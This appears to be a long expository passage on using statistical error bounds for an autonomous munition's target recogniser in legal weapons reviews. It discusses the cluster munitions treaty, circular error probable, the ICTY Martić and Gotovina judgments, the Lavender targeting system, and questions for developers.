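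Dud rates are hard to calculate from counts of unexploded bomblets after a war, because the calculation also requires the number that landed. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2012) puts the number of unexploded bomblets left by the 2006 war in Lebanon at almost a million. At a 1% dud rate, a million duds would take 100 million bomblets, or about 350,000 rockets carrying 288 each, so the actual rate was almost certainly far higher. The American limit did not apply to that war, and the count cannot show how a weapon that passed a 1% test would have performed.

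### Why the cluster munitions treaty has no failure rate

States in the CCW spent nearly seven weeks of 2008 negotiating a text on cluster munitions and did not agree. Another group of states, without several of the major military powers, concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions in the same year. It bans the weapons without mentioning a dud rate. In the United Nations text, a cluster munition is one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. A munition escapes the ban if it has all of these features:

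- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- more than four kilograms in each submunition
- submunitions designed to detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each

An examiner can check most of this list with one specimen and its drawings. States do not have to agree on the hardness of the test ground or the number of trials, and a state that distrusts another's test reports can still count and weigh the submunitions.

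The text also gives the exemption's purpose, which is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A limit on duds would serve only the second aim. If all 288 bomblets in a rocket explode, they leave no duds but can still hit people across a wide area. The limits on number and weight address that danger as well, which is probably one reason the negotiators preferred them.

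The disadvantage of a list of required features is that it does not measure performance. A shell could release eight submunitions of five kilograms, each with both electronic safety features and the recogniser of the example munition. It would meet every condition even if the recogniser classified 10% of civilian vehicles as tanks, because the third condition concerns what the submunition is designed to do, not how often it succeeds. The states that wrote this exemption had in mind munitions that find their own targets, but they set no limit on how often such munitions may select the wrong one.

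### Circular error probable

Dispersion is the scatter of rounds aimed at the same point. Gunners and engineers often summarise it as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the rounds land.

If the scatter follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the chance that a round lands farther than *r* from the aim point is exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Setting this to one half gives a CEP of σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ, and the chance becomes

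(1/2)^((*r*/CEP)²).

With a CEP of 100 metres, half the rounds land more than 100 metres away, one in 16 lands more than 200 metres away, and one in 512 lands more than 300 metres away. People sometimes mistake CEP for the edge of the danger area.

Like an error rate, a CEP describes many rounds and does not predict where the next one will land. It applies to a particular weapon at a particular range. It can also mislead, because rounds that a battery fires within a few minutes meet the same wind, and if the crew has misjudged it, the rounds all miss on the same side. Rounds also usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, which a single radius does not show.

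### Martić and the rockets on Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, the forces of Milan Martić, president of a self-declared Serb republic inside Croatia, fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The attacks killed seven people and injured 214. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Martić, and its trial judgment, ICTY (2007), discusses the rocket's mechanics.

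The Orkan is unguided. Each rocket in this attack carried 288 bomblets, which it ejected 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground. Each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill within ten metres, and the bomblets of one rocket covered about two hectares. The error in the rocket's position when it opened grew with the firing range, reaching about 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of 50 kilometres. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

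An expert witness calculated the scatter from the rocket's firing tables. At 49 kilometres, it formed an ellipse that reached 972 metres from the centre in one direction and 1,032 metres in the other, an area of about 315 hectares. If the rocket were equally likely to open above any part of the ellipse, a given building would fall within the two hectares its bomblets cover about once in 160 rockets. If the bursts followed a bell curve instead, a building near the centre would be covered more often, but a crew firing at one ministry would still mostly hit other things.

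The judges did not make this calculation but concluded from the rocket's characteristics and the range "in this specific instance" that it was incapable of hitting specific targets. It therefore made no difference whether Zagreb contained military targets. A report by Martić's army named the Ministry of Defence, the presidential palace and Plešo airport as targets. Of these targets, the rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The judges inferred from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully made civilians the object of the attack.

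On appeal, the defence argued that the Orkan was precise even at maximum range and cited a memorandum by UN military observers that gave a typical ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges (ICTY, 2008) rejected the figure because nobody had explained how the observers calculated it, and the scatter depends on the firing range, among other factors. They added that even this smaller ellipse would hardly have made the trial finding unreasonable. They did not explain why, and the remark is open to doubt for the airport, which is much larger than 180 metres.

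Neither judgment sets a level of dispersion above which a rocket becomes unlawful. The trial judges called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon", which seems to cover every possible use, while the appeal judges upheld the finding "in the circumstances of the case". The narrower version fits the evidence better, because the error of 1,000 metres applies to a rocket fired at its maximum range. At a shorter range, against troops in open country, the figures would be different and the verdict might be too. The Orkan's figures thus depend on range, as the example munition's depend on the stratum.

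### Gotovina and the 200 metres

Three months later the Croatian army attacked the same Serb republic and shelled four of its towns, Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. In 2011 the tribunal sentenced General Ante Gotovina to 24 years in prison and his co-accused Mladen Markač to 18. Much of the case depended on where the shells had landed. The trial judges assumed that the gunners had aimed at a military target if a shell landed within 200 metres of it, and treated every impact farther away as evidence of indiscriminate fire.

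None of the witnesses had proposed 200 metres. The appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), summarises their evidence. Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said that for a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres, internal factors could move the impact by up to 55 metres in range and 5 metres sideways, and each external factor, such as wind or air temperature, could move it another 18 to 60 metres. Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief, gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance and about 15 metres along the axis for a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres. Leslie, a UN officer who had been in Knin, considered a first shot within 400 metres of the target acceptable.

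The appeal judges unanimously found that the 200-metre rule was an error. The trial judges had not linked it to any evidence or explained how they arrived at it. They had also applied it equally to all four towns, although the guns were about 19 kilometres from Benkovac and up to 27 kilometres from Knin. For Obrovac, they had made no finding about the guns or their distance.

The appeal judges then overturned the convictions by three votes to two and acquitted both men. Without an established range of error, the majority could not rule out that the Croatian gunners had aimed every shell at a legitimate target, which in Knin might have included moving military vehicles. Gotovina's lawyers had claimed that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution had not rebutted this.

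The CEP formula shows how much depended on the missing figure. According to SENSE, a news agency that reported on the tribunal, the trial judges counted 600 shells on Knin on the first day and 300 on the second. Suppose gunners had aimed all 900 at military targets and the scatter followed a bell curve:

| CEP of the guns | Shells more than 200 m from the target | Shells more than 700 m from the target |
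|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 56 | 0 |
| 150 m | 262 | 0 |
| 200 m | 450 | 0.2 |
| 400 m | 757 | 108 |

Lawful fire would break the 200-metre rule dozens or hundreds of times in every row, so counting impacts beyond 200 metres proves little without knowing the CEP. The prosecution's claim that some shells landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target is more informative. If the CEP were 200 metres or less, such misses would hardly ever happen by chance, and a rough estimate of the guns' accuracy would have been enough to rule out chance. They would be unremarkable with a CEP of 400 metres.

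The two dissenting judges thought the majority had asked for too much. According to another SENSE report, Judge Pocar asked whether the majority thought the right standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero. Judge Agius said the majority had in effect extended the margin of error without limit, which would make it practically impossible to find any attack indiscriminate. The majority replied partly in a footnote, saying it took no position on whether using weapons with a particular range of error would be lawful.

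The judges in Martić used the weapon's dispersion to draw a conclusion about the attack, while those in Gotovina used dispersion to try to work out from the craters what the gunners had aimed at. In Martić, an expert had calculated the dispersion for that rocket at about that range. The 200 metres used in Gotovina was not specific to any gun or range, which was a weakness because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A probabilistic bound would have the same weakness if the maker computed it for a mix of terrain unlike the place of an attack.

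### How a recogniser's errors differ

Four features of mines and shells make their error figures usable, and a learned recogniser has each of them only in part.

A shell's scatter has stable physical causes. Engineers can measure the effects of wind, air temperature and muzzle velocity separately and combine them, which is why an expert could calculate the Orkan's error at 49 kilometres from a table. The maker of a recogniser can publish a similar table, with an error rate for each stratum, and a court could use it much as the judges in Martić used the firing tables. However, while engineers can fill the gaps between the entries of a firing table, as they can for a fuse tested at a few temperatures, nobody can reliably do so for a recogniser.

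Armies commonly accept ammunition by testing a sample from each lot and keeping the rest. If 29 mines from a lot of 10,000 all destroy themselves on time, the army can say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the lot will fail to do so. This works because the sample comes from the same population as the mines the army will use. Copies of a frozen recogniser are all identical, so testers have to sample situations instead of munitions, and they cannot draw a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet in a future battle. A fault in the recogniser therefore affects every munition with that version of the software, much as a manufacturing defect can affect an entire lot.

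Physical errors are also mostly unrelated to who is nearby. Wind pushes a shell off course regardless of what is on the ground, although bomblets do fail more often in soft ground, such as ploughed fields where farmers will later work. Suppose a shell that misses its target lands at random in a square kilometre with 20 civilian vehicles and damages any vehicle within 20 metres. About one miss in 40 will then damage a vehicle. A false declaration always sends the munition towards a civilian vehicle, because a civilian vehicle triggered it. A 1% error rate for the recogniser is therefore not comparable to a 1% chance that a shell goes astray. The recogniser's errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people, for example if farmers in one district drive the kind of vehicle that it confuses with a tank.

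Finally, an enemy can do little to affect a fuse or the wind. Moving his headquarters next to a school makes a weapon's scatter more harmful but doesn't change the scatter itself. He can increase the circular error probable (CEP) of satellite-guided weapons by jamming their navigation. His influence over a learned recogniser goes much further, because he can look for situations in which it errs and reproduce them.

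A false declaration rate behaves much like a dud rate when these differences are small, as they are within one stratum, over a short period, against an enemy who has not yet adapted, and with errors that come mainly from sensor noise and the angle of view. Under those conditions, a state that accepts dud rates as a form of evidence has little reason to reject false declaration rates. It would still have to decide how high a rate to accept, and neither the mine protocol nor the two judgments would help, since none of them limits how often a weapon may choose the wrong target.

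In one respect, a target recogniser could give a court better evidence than a gun. No one can fire the same shell again in the same wind to find out whether it landed where it did by accident. But if a munition transmitted its images before it struck, an expert could run them through the same version of the software and see whether it had identified a bus as a tank. If the images were lost with the munition, the judges would have only the error rate, and could not tell from it whether the munition had made a mistake or someone had sent it there on purpose.

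## Using the statement in a legal review

A legal reviewer has to judge a weapon before it is used in war, whereas judges look at its errors after an attack. Suppose a lawyer in a defence ministry must decide whether the army may adopt the example munition. The developer claims that it makes false declarations on at most 2% of civilian vehicles, with 95% confidence. The lawyer has asked for the counts behind the claim, so the file also includes an upper bound for each stratum: 1.0% for the countryside by day, 2.3% for the countryside at night, and 10.2% for towns.

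### What the review has to settle

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the steps of a review. The reviewer checks that Article 36 applies, then looks for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If there is none, the reviewer measures the weapon against the general rules. The reviewer asks whether the weapon's normal or expected use would be lawful, not whether somebody could misuse it. The review covers all international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law, but not the weapon's efficiency or price, or the ethics of building it.

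The duty begins when a state starts to study a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

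The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) lists technical factors for reviewers to consider. These include the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, with failure rates as an example, and whether users can confine the weapon's foreseeable effects to the target. An error rate is therefore relevant to the review, but the guide does not set a limit on it.

No treaty specifically bans a munition like the example, so the reviewer turns to the general rules. The most serious finding would be that it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could direct it at a specific military objective even in normal use. The test figures are evidence against this, because the munition declares about 90% of tanks to be targets and, even in towns, probably no more than about 10% of civilian vehicles, which is far better than chance.

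That does not make it safe in a town. With two tanks among 100 civilian vehicles and the measured urban rate of 5%, a munition that flew on after each declaration would average five false declarations and 1.8 correct ones, so nearly three in four would be wrong. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the munition is not indiscriminate by nature but that its use in such a town would be indiscriminate.

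The reviewer must also decide whether users can limit the munition's effects as the law requires. The rate is of little help here, because the answer depends mostly on the warhead's blast, what the munition does if it finds no target, and whether the operator can set the area and duration of the search.

A bound is most useful for deciding whether the munition's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, if the developer reports each stratum separately. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He thinks the reviewer should turn those results into a checklist for commanders. Australia's guidance similarly allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations".

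### A draft decision

For the example munition, the reviewer might write:

- The army may not use the munition over towns or villages.
- At night, the army may use it over open country only if an operator confirms each target before the munition attacks.
- By day, over open country, it may attack without confirmation if the search covers at most 20 square kilometres and intelligence staff expect at most 20 civilian vehicles there.
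- The operator must set the munition to break off before dusk and before it reaches a village.
- This approval covers only the tested version of the recogniser, in conditions that the test included. It lapses after six months or after 500 expected encounters with civilian vehicles, whichever comes sooner.

The refusal for towns is the easiest part to defend. Among 20 urban vehicles, the chance of at least one false declaration is 64% at the measured rate and 88% at the upper bound.

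The condition for night use follows a suggestion by Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, a military lawyer, in the International Review of the Red Cross issue *New technologies and warfare* (2012). They propose first using autonomous systems in a mode where a person approves each attack. Analysis after each mission would then gradually show how reliably the system identifies lawful targets. At night, the bound on the chance of a false declaration among 20 vehicles is more than one in three. If operators reject four out of five false declarations, the bound drops to about 9%. Operators may reject fewer, because a lorry that the recogniser misclassifies as a tank may also look like one to a tired person watching a small screen.

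The daytime approval caps both the search area and the number of vehicles because the two caps fail in different ways. The operator controls the search area exactly but can only estimate the traffic. If he expects 20 vehicles and there are 40, the upper limit on the chance of a false declaration rises from 18% to 33%. With only a vehicle cap, he could send the munition over a huge area he believes is empty.

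A limit of 500 vehicle encounters allows 25 searches of areas with 20 vehicles each, which an army at war would consider very few. The same limit allows 100 searches of areas with five vehicles each, so counting in vehicles gives commanders a reason to search areas with fewer of them.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 requires an expiry date. Under Australia's guidance, the review of an autonomous weapon continues throughout its life. Buchan thinks a new review is required only when the weapon changes materially or the state's legal obligations change. He would not count making a drone lighter to save fuel as a material change. Retraining a recogniser probably would count, because it could change which vehicles the weapon attacks. An enemy's new camouflage doesn't change the weapon, so Buchan's test would not clearly require a new review. The expiry date covers this case, and even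 on Buchan's view a reviewer can make it a condition of approval.

### An 18% chance

The approved use carries a risk too. If the munition errs on 1.0% of civilian vehicles, the upper bound for daytime countryside, the chance of at least one false declaration in a search depends on the number of vehicles:

| Civilian vehicles in the search area | Chance of at least one false declaration |
|---|---|
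| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 40 | 33% |

These percentages assume that errors on different vehicles are independent, which they may not be. But the 18% doesn't need this assumption if the testers flew the 300 rural encounters as 15 separate searches past 20 vehicles each. No search produced an error, so the rule for a clean test gives an upper bound per search of

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%.

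The searches only have to be independent of each other. Stating the result per search also makes it easier for a lawyer to judge. Fifteen searches without an error cannot rule out a weapon that goes wrong in nearly one search in five. Reducing the bound to 5% per search would take 59 error-free searches past 1,180 vehicles, and reaching 1% would take 299 searches past 5,980.

The reviewer has also chosen the stratum with the best results, which makes a lucky result more likely. If all three bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence, the daytime bound is 1.4%, and the chance for 20 vehicles rises to nearly a quarter.

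However, 18% is an upper limit, not a forecast. If an analyst started by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after 300 encounters without a false declaration they would put the chance of one among the next 20 vehicles at 20/321, or about 6%. The difference matters in law because the rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and an expectation is closer to 6% than to 18%. But a reviewer has to protect people from a weapon that may be worse than its test suggests, which is a reason to use the upper limit. Unlike the 6%, the upper limit also does not depend on the analyst's starting belief.

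The law does not establish whether either figure is acceptable, since the Protocol contains no number and the judges in the Martić and Gotovina cases did not supply one. Backstrom and Henderson apply an ordinary engineering standard to choosing targets. An army might want munitions that explode reliably 95% of the time, but a weapon that identified targets with the same reliability would fire at an unlawful target one time in twenty. They ask whether anyone would accept that.

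"One time in twenty" could refer to vehicles or to attacks. In towns, the example munition has erred on one civilian vehicle in twenty. Allowing one false declaration in twenty is a much stricter standard. In a search area with two tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, the munition could err on only about 0.5% of the civilian vehicles, and showing that would take about 630 test encounters without an error.

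A defender of the daytime approval would point out that a tank column may threaten many people, and that the commander's other options, such as artillery, may endanger the same farmers. An opponent would reply that the army is launching a weapon that may select a farmer's lorry as its target, without having told the farmer about the 18%.

### Whether test results are enough without an explanation

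Most of the legal writers agree that a reviewer needs test results, but they disagree about whether results can be enough when nobody can explain why the software produced them.

Backstrom and Henderson come closest to accepting statistical evidence. They write that reliability is never simply yes or no, because any measurement of it has a confidence level and needs a minimum number of tests. A tracer bullet can have a low confidence level, since little depends on it, but an autonomous weapon's target recognition may need a very high one. If a state cannot afford enough tests, they advise limiting the approved uses until experience in the field raises confidence to the required level.

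They also argue that a test too short to reach the required confidence may be worse than useless, since its conclusions can only mislead. That goes too far if the tester publishes the bound. Thirty encounters without an error support an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate, and this result misleads only if a manager reports it as "passed, no errors".

Buchan is more cautious. He writes that a weapon may have a very good record of distinguishing soldiers from civilians, but without a sound technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". Luck can mean two things here. The testers may have happened to draw easy vehicles, which a bound accounts for. But the recogniser may also have given right answers for a bad reason, for example because every tank on the range stood in churned-up mud. Testing more vehicles from the same range would not reveal this, so Buchan's objection is correct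 for the second kind of luck.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises the same worry in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre on the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. He asks whether an AI process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating, and whether good test answers justify using a system that may reach them for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic disastrously. He leaves the question open, but notes that autonomous functions that search for and identify targets already exist, and that a state fighting for its survival will probably use them whatever the stricter readings of the law require.

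*Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, gives legal reasons for wanting explanations. The rules on attacks refer to human judgment. Combatants must make an honest determination from the available facts, and commanders must verify that a target is military and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" are possible in this weighing. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly make these judgments without knowing what led the software to its output.

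How much of this applies to the example munition depends on what the software decides. The recogniser does not judge whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting or weigh military advantage. The commander weighs military advantage before launch, and for that he needs to know how often the munition goes wrong more than why. Suppose there is one tank among the 20 civilian vehicles and the error rate is at its 1.0% limit. The commander can then weigh about an 82% chance of attacking the tank against a 10% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, with an 8% chance of attacking nothing. If the tank has left, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is 18% and there is no military advantage to set against it.

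Sullivan's point about verification is harder to answer, because the munition does the last check without a human. An explanation would help most where errors follow a pattern. If the developers know that the recogniser relies on the shape of the roof, an operator can avoid using the munition near vans with ladders. A bound for each stratum can also reveal such patterns, but only those the testers thought to look for.

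An explanation also doesn't guarantee lawful results. Backstrom and Henderson describe an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under a load of 150 kilograms, so a person stepping on it should not set it off. The rule is easy to understand, but they cite research in which a nine-year-old girl weighing 40 kilograms exerted a force of 167 kilograms while running downhill barefoot. A reviewer who relied on the explanation would have missed this danger, which a test using the footfalls of running children would have exposed.

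Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he expects strict conditions, such as limiting the weapon to purely defensive use or to stable environments, or keeping it under direct human control throughout. If no condition is enough, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. This rule is workable for the example munition. The developer cannot explain the recogniser, so the approval allows attacks without human confirmation only over open country by day, where the evidence is strongest.

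### Who should set the limit

Someone still has to choose a number, and a lawyer reviewing one weapon alone is badly placed to do it. Boothby expects states to treat trust in an AI system as a matter of degree. National policy would set a threshold for each kind of use, based on the system's function and the consequences of failure, and testers would check each weapon against it. He imagines a scale from zero to ten, on which a decision to use nuclear weapons would need a ten and most uses of force a high score.

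Nobody has defined what a seven on that scale would mean, and no amount of testing could show a ten. A bound has units, so if national policy limited the chance of a false declaration to 5% per search, the reviewer could calculate how many civilian vehicles a search area may contain. With the 1.0% bound, the maximum would be five.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way to choose such limits. They rate risks by likelihood and severity, and they want a forum of many interested groups to deliberate and decide how much risk is tolerable. This makes sense because a limit such as 5% cannot be derived from the text of the Protocol. Setting it requires a judgment about how much risk, and to whom, a military advantage justifies, and the people who make that judgment should have to defend it to others.

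The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to say which community should decide. The people most exposed to the munition are farmers near a future front line, probably in another country. A forum in the buying state's capital would hear from its generals and arms makers, and perhaps from some humanitarian organisations, but hardly from the farmers. An international forum could include them in principle, but the Geneva negotiators could not even agree on the word "predictable".

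The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has taken a more legal approach, trying to clarify what existing rules require. Its 2021 report, by Boulanin and colleagues, examined the limits that the law places on autonomous weapons and their users. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) continued this work in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examining what the law permits, prohibits and requires. Such clarification could settle, for instance, whether a commander must foresee each target or only the kind of target, but it seems unlikely to produce a percentage.

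Until a state adopts a threshold, the reviewer can only state the risk openly. If the reviewer writes "up to an 18% chance per search" in the approval instead of "sufficiently reliable", a minister or a court can at least see the risk the reviewer accepted and disagree with that choice.

### One attack and the average

The law of distinction applies to each attack separately. A soldier who sees a bus full of passengers cannot justify firing at it by pointing out that her last 99 targets were tanks. Some would conclude that an error rate averaged over many attacks, however low, cannot show that any one of them was lawful.

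But the law also judges attackers by what they could know at the time. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into dense woodland after hearing something move. One has no other information and probably commits an indiscriminate attack. The other is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy will attack from those trees, so she probably does not. Similarly, an operator who launches the example munition does not know which vehicles it will meet, and the bound for that stratum is part of what he knows about them.

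The review then depends largely on what counts as the attack. If it is the launch, the operator's decision covers the whole search, and the relevant risk is the 18%. If the munition's final dive is a separate attack, no person has judged that target, and a rate measured on other vehicles is a poor substitute for that judgment. Treating the launch as the attack makes bounds useful to lawyers, but it also gives armies a reason to call ever longer searches a single attack. The cap on area in the draft approval guards against that.

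An average also stops being a good excuse once the army knows more about the munition's errors. Suppose investigators find that three of its false declarations involved the same model of flatbed lorry. An operator who then sends it down a road where those lorries drive cannot plead a 1% average, because he has good reason to expect an attack on one of them.

It is safer to require the munition to meet the standard for distinguishing targets, and then to weigh the remaining expected harm in the proportionality assessment. A lawyer might instead treat false declarations only as incidental harm, but that normally means damage around a military target, such as a house next to a tank. In a false declaration, the munition targets the civilian vehicle itself by mistake. If such mistakes only had to be proportionate, a valuable enough tank would justify a high error rate.

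### Precautions instead of a quota

The Protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and it sets no acceptable error rate. The upper bound on the munition's error rate is 1.0% by day and 2.3% at night, so a commander who can wait until morning without losing the target has to wait, even if national policy allows rates of up to 3%.

A threshold can therefore work only as a ceiling, above which nobody may use the weapon even if no better option exists. Being below the ceiling is not enough to permit use, because the duty to look for a better option continues. The rates are still useful there, because a commander needs to compare them to choose the less harmful option. The same applies to the developer. If raising the recogniser's threshold would halve the false declarations and miss only a few more tanks, the reviewer should ask why the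 developer has not raised it.

### Comparing the munition with people

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, and probably make more as fighting speeds up. But he considers it important that people can usually find out how a human mistake happened and learn from it, while with AI they may not be able to do so in time, or at all.

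Comparing the munition with human crews also requires evidence that is rarely available. A general figure for human error is not comparable to the munition's 1.0%, because it would come from different vehicles, lighting and sensors. A fair test would show trained crews recordings of the same encounters and give them the same time to decide.

Even then, a small test provides little evidence. Suppose the crews mistake two of the 300 rural vehicles for tanks and the munition mistakes none. If the crews and the munition were equally good, and each disagreement were equally likely to favour either, both disagreements would favour the munition a quarter of the time. Five disagreements would all favour it only about 3% of the time, but at the crews' error rate, finding five would take about 750 vehicles.

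The choice of comparator matters too. A pilot who is unsure can fly past again or leave without attacking, so a test that forces crews to answer "tank" or "lorry" within a second understates their accuracy. The army's real alternative may also be the munition with an operator who confirms each target. If that combination makes fewer errors than either alone, showing that the munition makes fewer errors than an unaided soldier does not show that the army took every feasible precaution.

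### Lavender and the 90%

A reported case from the war in Gaza shows how a rate measured on a sample can come to be treated as permission. Lavender is an Israeli system that combines data about people and marks some of them as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but does not carry out attacks. Yuval Abraham reported on it in *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024), drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers.

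According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that about 90% belonged to the groups. The army then allowed wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The article reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people at one stage.

The army disputed this account, denying that it used an AI system to decide who was a militant. It described its systems as tools that assist analysts, who must check independently that each target is lawful. Buchan, who cites the article, also describes human analysts examining each marked person before more senior officers decide. The accounts therefore differ on how thorough the checks were.

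If the officers' account is correct, the figure was used wrongly in several ways. The 90% is the share of marked people who were correctly marked, so a tenth of the list, or 3,700 of 37,000 people, would have been wrongly marked. It does not measure the share of Gaza's civilians whom the system marked, which is the kind of rate that the example munition's bound describes. If the sample had contained 300 people, 30 of them wrongly marked, the upper bound on the share of wrong marks would have been about 13%, or some 4,900 people on the list.

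The sample also covers only the settings that the staff checked. An officer told Abraham that the number of people on the list depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the system classifies with less confidence, so the share of errors would presumably rise, and the 90% figure would no longer apply.

The most serious problem is that the sample reportedly replaced the individual check instead of informing it. A 10% error rate is a strong reason to examine each name carefully, because there are many errors to find. On this account, treating 90% accuracy as good enough led to names not being examined carefully. A reviewer can guard against this by writing the human check into the approval, with a minimum standard for what the analyst must establish, so that a good test result cannot be used to shorten the check.

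Buchan considers Lavender a means of warfare because it directly affects the army's capacity to attack, and concludes that Article 36 covers it even though people make the final decisions. A ministry that reviewed only munitions would miss software like Lavender that proposes targets.

### Reviewers without statistics or data

Many reviewers are lawyers who have never calculated a confidence bound. Buchan writes that they must understand the weapon well enough to follow its training, test results and likely effects, though they need not be technology experts. He adds that a commander and a legal adviser in the field will often lack this knowledge and may have no experts to ask. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) notes that the ICRC regards review as an ongoing duty, so reviewers need technical help again whenever an army modifies a weapon in a way that affects its use.

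The lack of statistical skill is the easier problem to fix. The example munition's results fit in a three-row table, and a statistician can recompute the bounds in a few minutes. If a test had no failures, a lawyer can check the bound by dividing three by the number of encounters.

Getting the data is harder. Backstrom and Henderson warn that a manufacturer may refuse to reveal enough about encrypted, proprietary software for the buyer to judge its reliability. Even the Pentagon has had limited access to contractors' test data, according to a 2008 report they cite. A small state that buys the munition ready-made may receive only a brochure with the pooled 1.0%. It still has to do its own review and can refuse to buy without the counts, but a state that urgently needs weapons has little power to insist.

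Backstrom and Henderson therefore want lawyers to take part before testing starts, so that engineers can turn the lawyers' concerns into requirements that a test can measure. A lawyer who worries about buses could ask for 300 encounters with buses while the test plan is still open, rather than note afterward that the test included only four.

Boothby says that testers need a complete list of everything that can make an AI system perform badly, and must test for all of it, but nobody could complete that list for a neural network. His related demand, that testers check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, is more practical. For the example munition, the equivalent would be a test of how often it breaks off its attack when it encounters snow, dusk or a village.

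### Questions for the developer

A reviewer who receives a probabilistic bound could put these questions to the developer before approving anything:

- What exactly did you count as a false declaration, and what number did you divide by?
- How many encounters and how many errors were there in each stratum, and on how many separate sorties?
- Did you define the strata, the confidence level and the length of the test before you saw any results?
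- How many versions of the recogniser did you test, how many times did you repeat the test, and what happened in the attempts that failed?
- Who labelled the vehicles, how often did two labellers disagree, and how did you settle the doubtful cases?
- Did the developers ever see the test pictures, or learn the scores on them, before they froze the software?
- At which threshold did you measure the false declarations, and how many tanks did the munition find at that same threshold?
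- What would the false declaration rate be at a stricter threshold, and why did you not choose it?
- Which vehicles did the munition get wrong, and may we see the pictures?
- Which weather, seasons, vehicles and disguises did the test leave out?
- How can an operator tell before launch that the tested conditions hold, and what does the munition do if they stop holding during the flight?
- What did people achieve on the same recordings, alone and together with the munition?
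- What did a red team achieve with full knowledge of the recogniser?
- Who will record errors in use, and how many errors will make you withdraw the munition?
- If the munition attacks a civilian vehicle, will its images survive so that someone can find out why?
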